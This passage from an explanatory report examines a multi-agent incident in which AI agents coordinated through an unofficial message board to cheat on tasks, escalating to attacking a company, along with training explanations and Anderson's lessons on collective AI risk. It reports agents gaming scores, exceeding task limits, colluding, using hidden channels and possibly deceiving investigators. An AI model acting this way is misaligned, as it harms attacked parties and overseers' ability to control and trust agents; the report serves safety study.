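The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive, and a second agent suggested that the action was less worrying because the board had approved it.

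METR warns that its analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was, and that it can't rule out deliberate deception. This warning applies to the description of PHASEONE[big] as a manager of hundreds of agents. Its assignments are on record, but the 10% figure depends on AI classifications, and METR got it by comparing two ways of counting. There is therefore much stronger evidence that a coordinator existed than for how much influence it had.

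### What earlier training may have taught the agents

OpenAI trains its models to launch subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes this taught the models that cooperating with other agents is useful, and that they carried this habit into tests where the tool was switched off. OpenAI had trained the internal model specifically to improve persistence and collaboration between agents.

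OpenAI reviewed the model's reasoning during training and found rare cases in which agents used improvised channels and training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

This evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it. The model had come across unofficial boards during training, so it may have learned directly that they were useful, without generalising from the official tool. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could train one version without the official tool and another with no chance to find unofficial boards, then give both impossible tasks and access to a board. OpenAI has not reported such a comparison. The question was out of scope for METR, which also couldn't query the internal model because OpenAI had locked it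 away after the incident.

Whatever the model learned in training, its instructions and software still had a large effect on its behavior. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and software it uses for its coding product, Codex, and the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI doesn't report whether the instructions would still work when an agent finds hundreds of peers already taking part in an attack.

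Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, draws four lessons for the Cooperative AI Foundation, where he is a research strategist. He argues that:

- agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group
- agents can go wrong together, because bad behaviour spreads between them or because something in a shared environment affects them all
- groups that escape control will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members
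- training has to strike a balance between too little cooperation, which leads to conflict, and too much, which leads to collusion

METR's findings, which came out after Anderson wrote, support some of these lessons better than others. The attack spread rapidly, and more than 90% of the established agents on the board joined in, which is strong evidence that agents can go wrong together. The evidence that the group corrupted its members is more mixed. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and METR's account supports this. But METR also describes agents going much further for the group than their own tasks required.

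The incident gives little support to the claim about ambition, as Anderson partly concedes. The group's methods became far more ambitious within three days, going from asking for hints to attacking a company, but most agents still had their original goal of getting a passing score.

Anderson also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs. This makes it less likely that the behaviour is peculiar to OpenAI's training, though Anthropic may train its models to use subagents in a similar way. He suggests finding out whether it does, because a habit that comes from one kind of training would be less worrying than a strategy that agents discover for themselves whenever it helps them succeed.

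Among other remedies, OpenAI plans to train agents to resist manipulation through channels they can't verify. Anderson warns that agents trained to resist one another could become harder for people to correct, a risk that Menon and colleagues also saw in resistance to drift. Agents that resist their peers can also reject good advice. If an agent had ignored every message on the board, its peers could not have drawn it into the attack, but it would also have ignored the veto that stopped the email.
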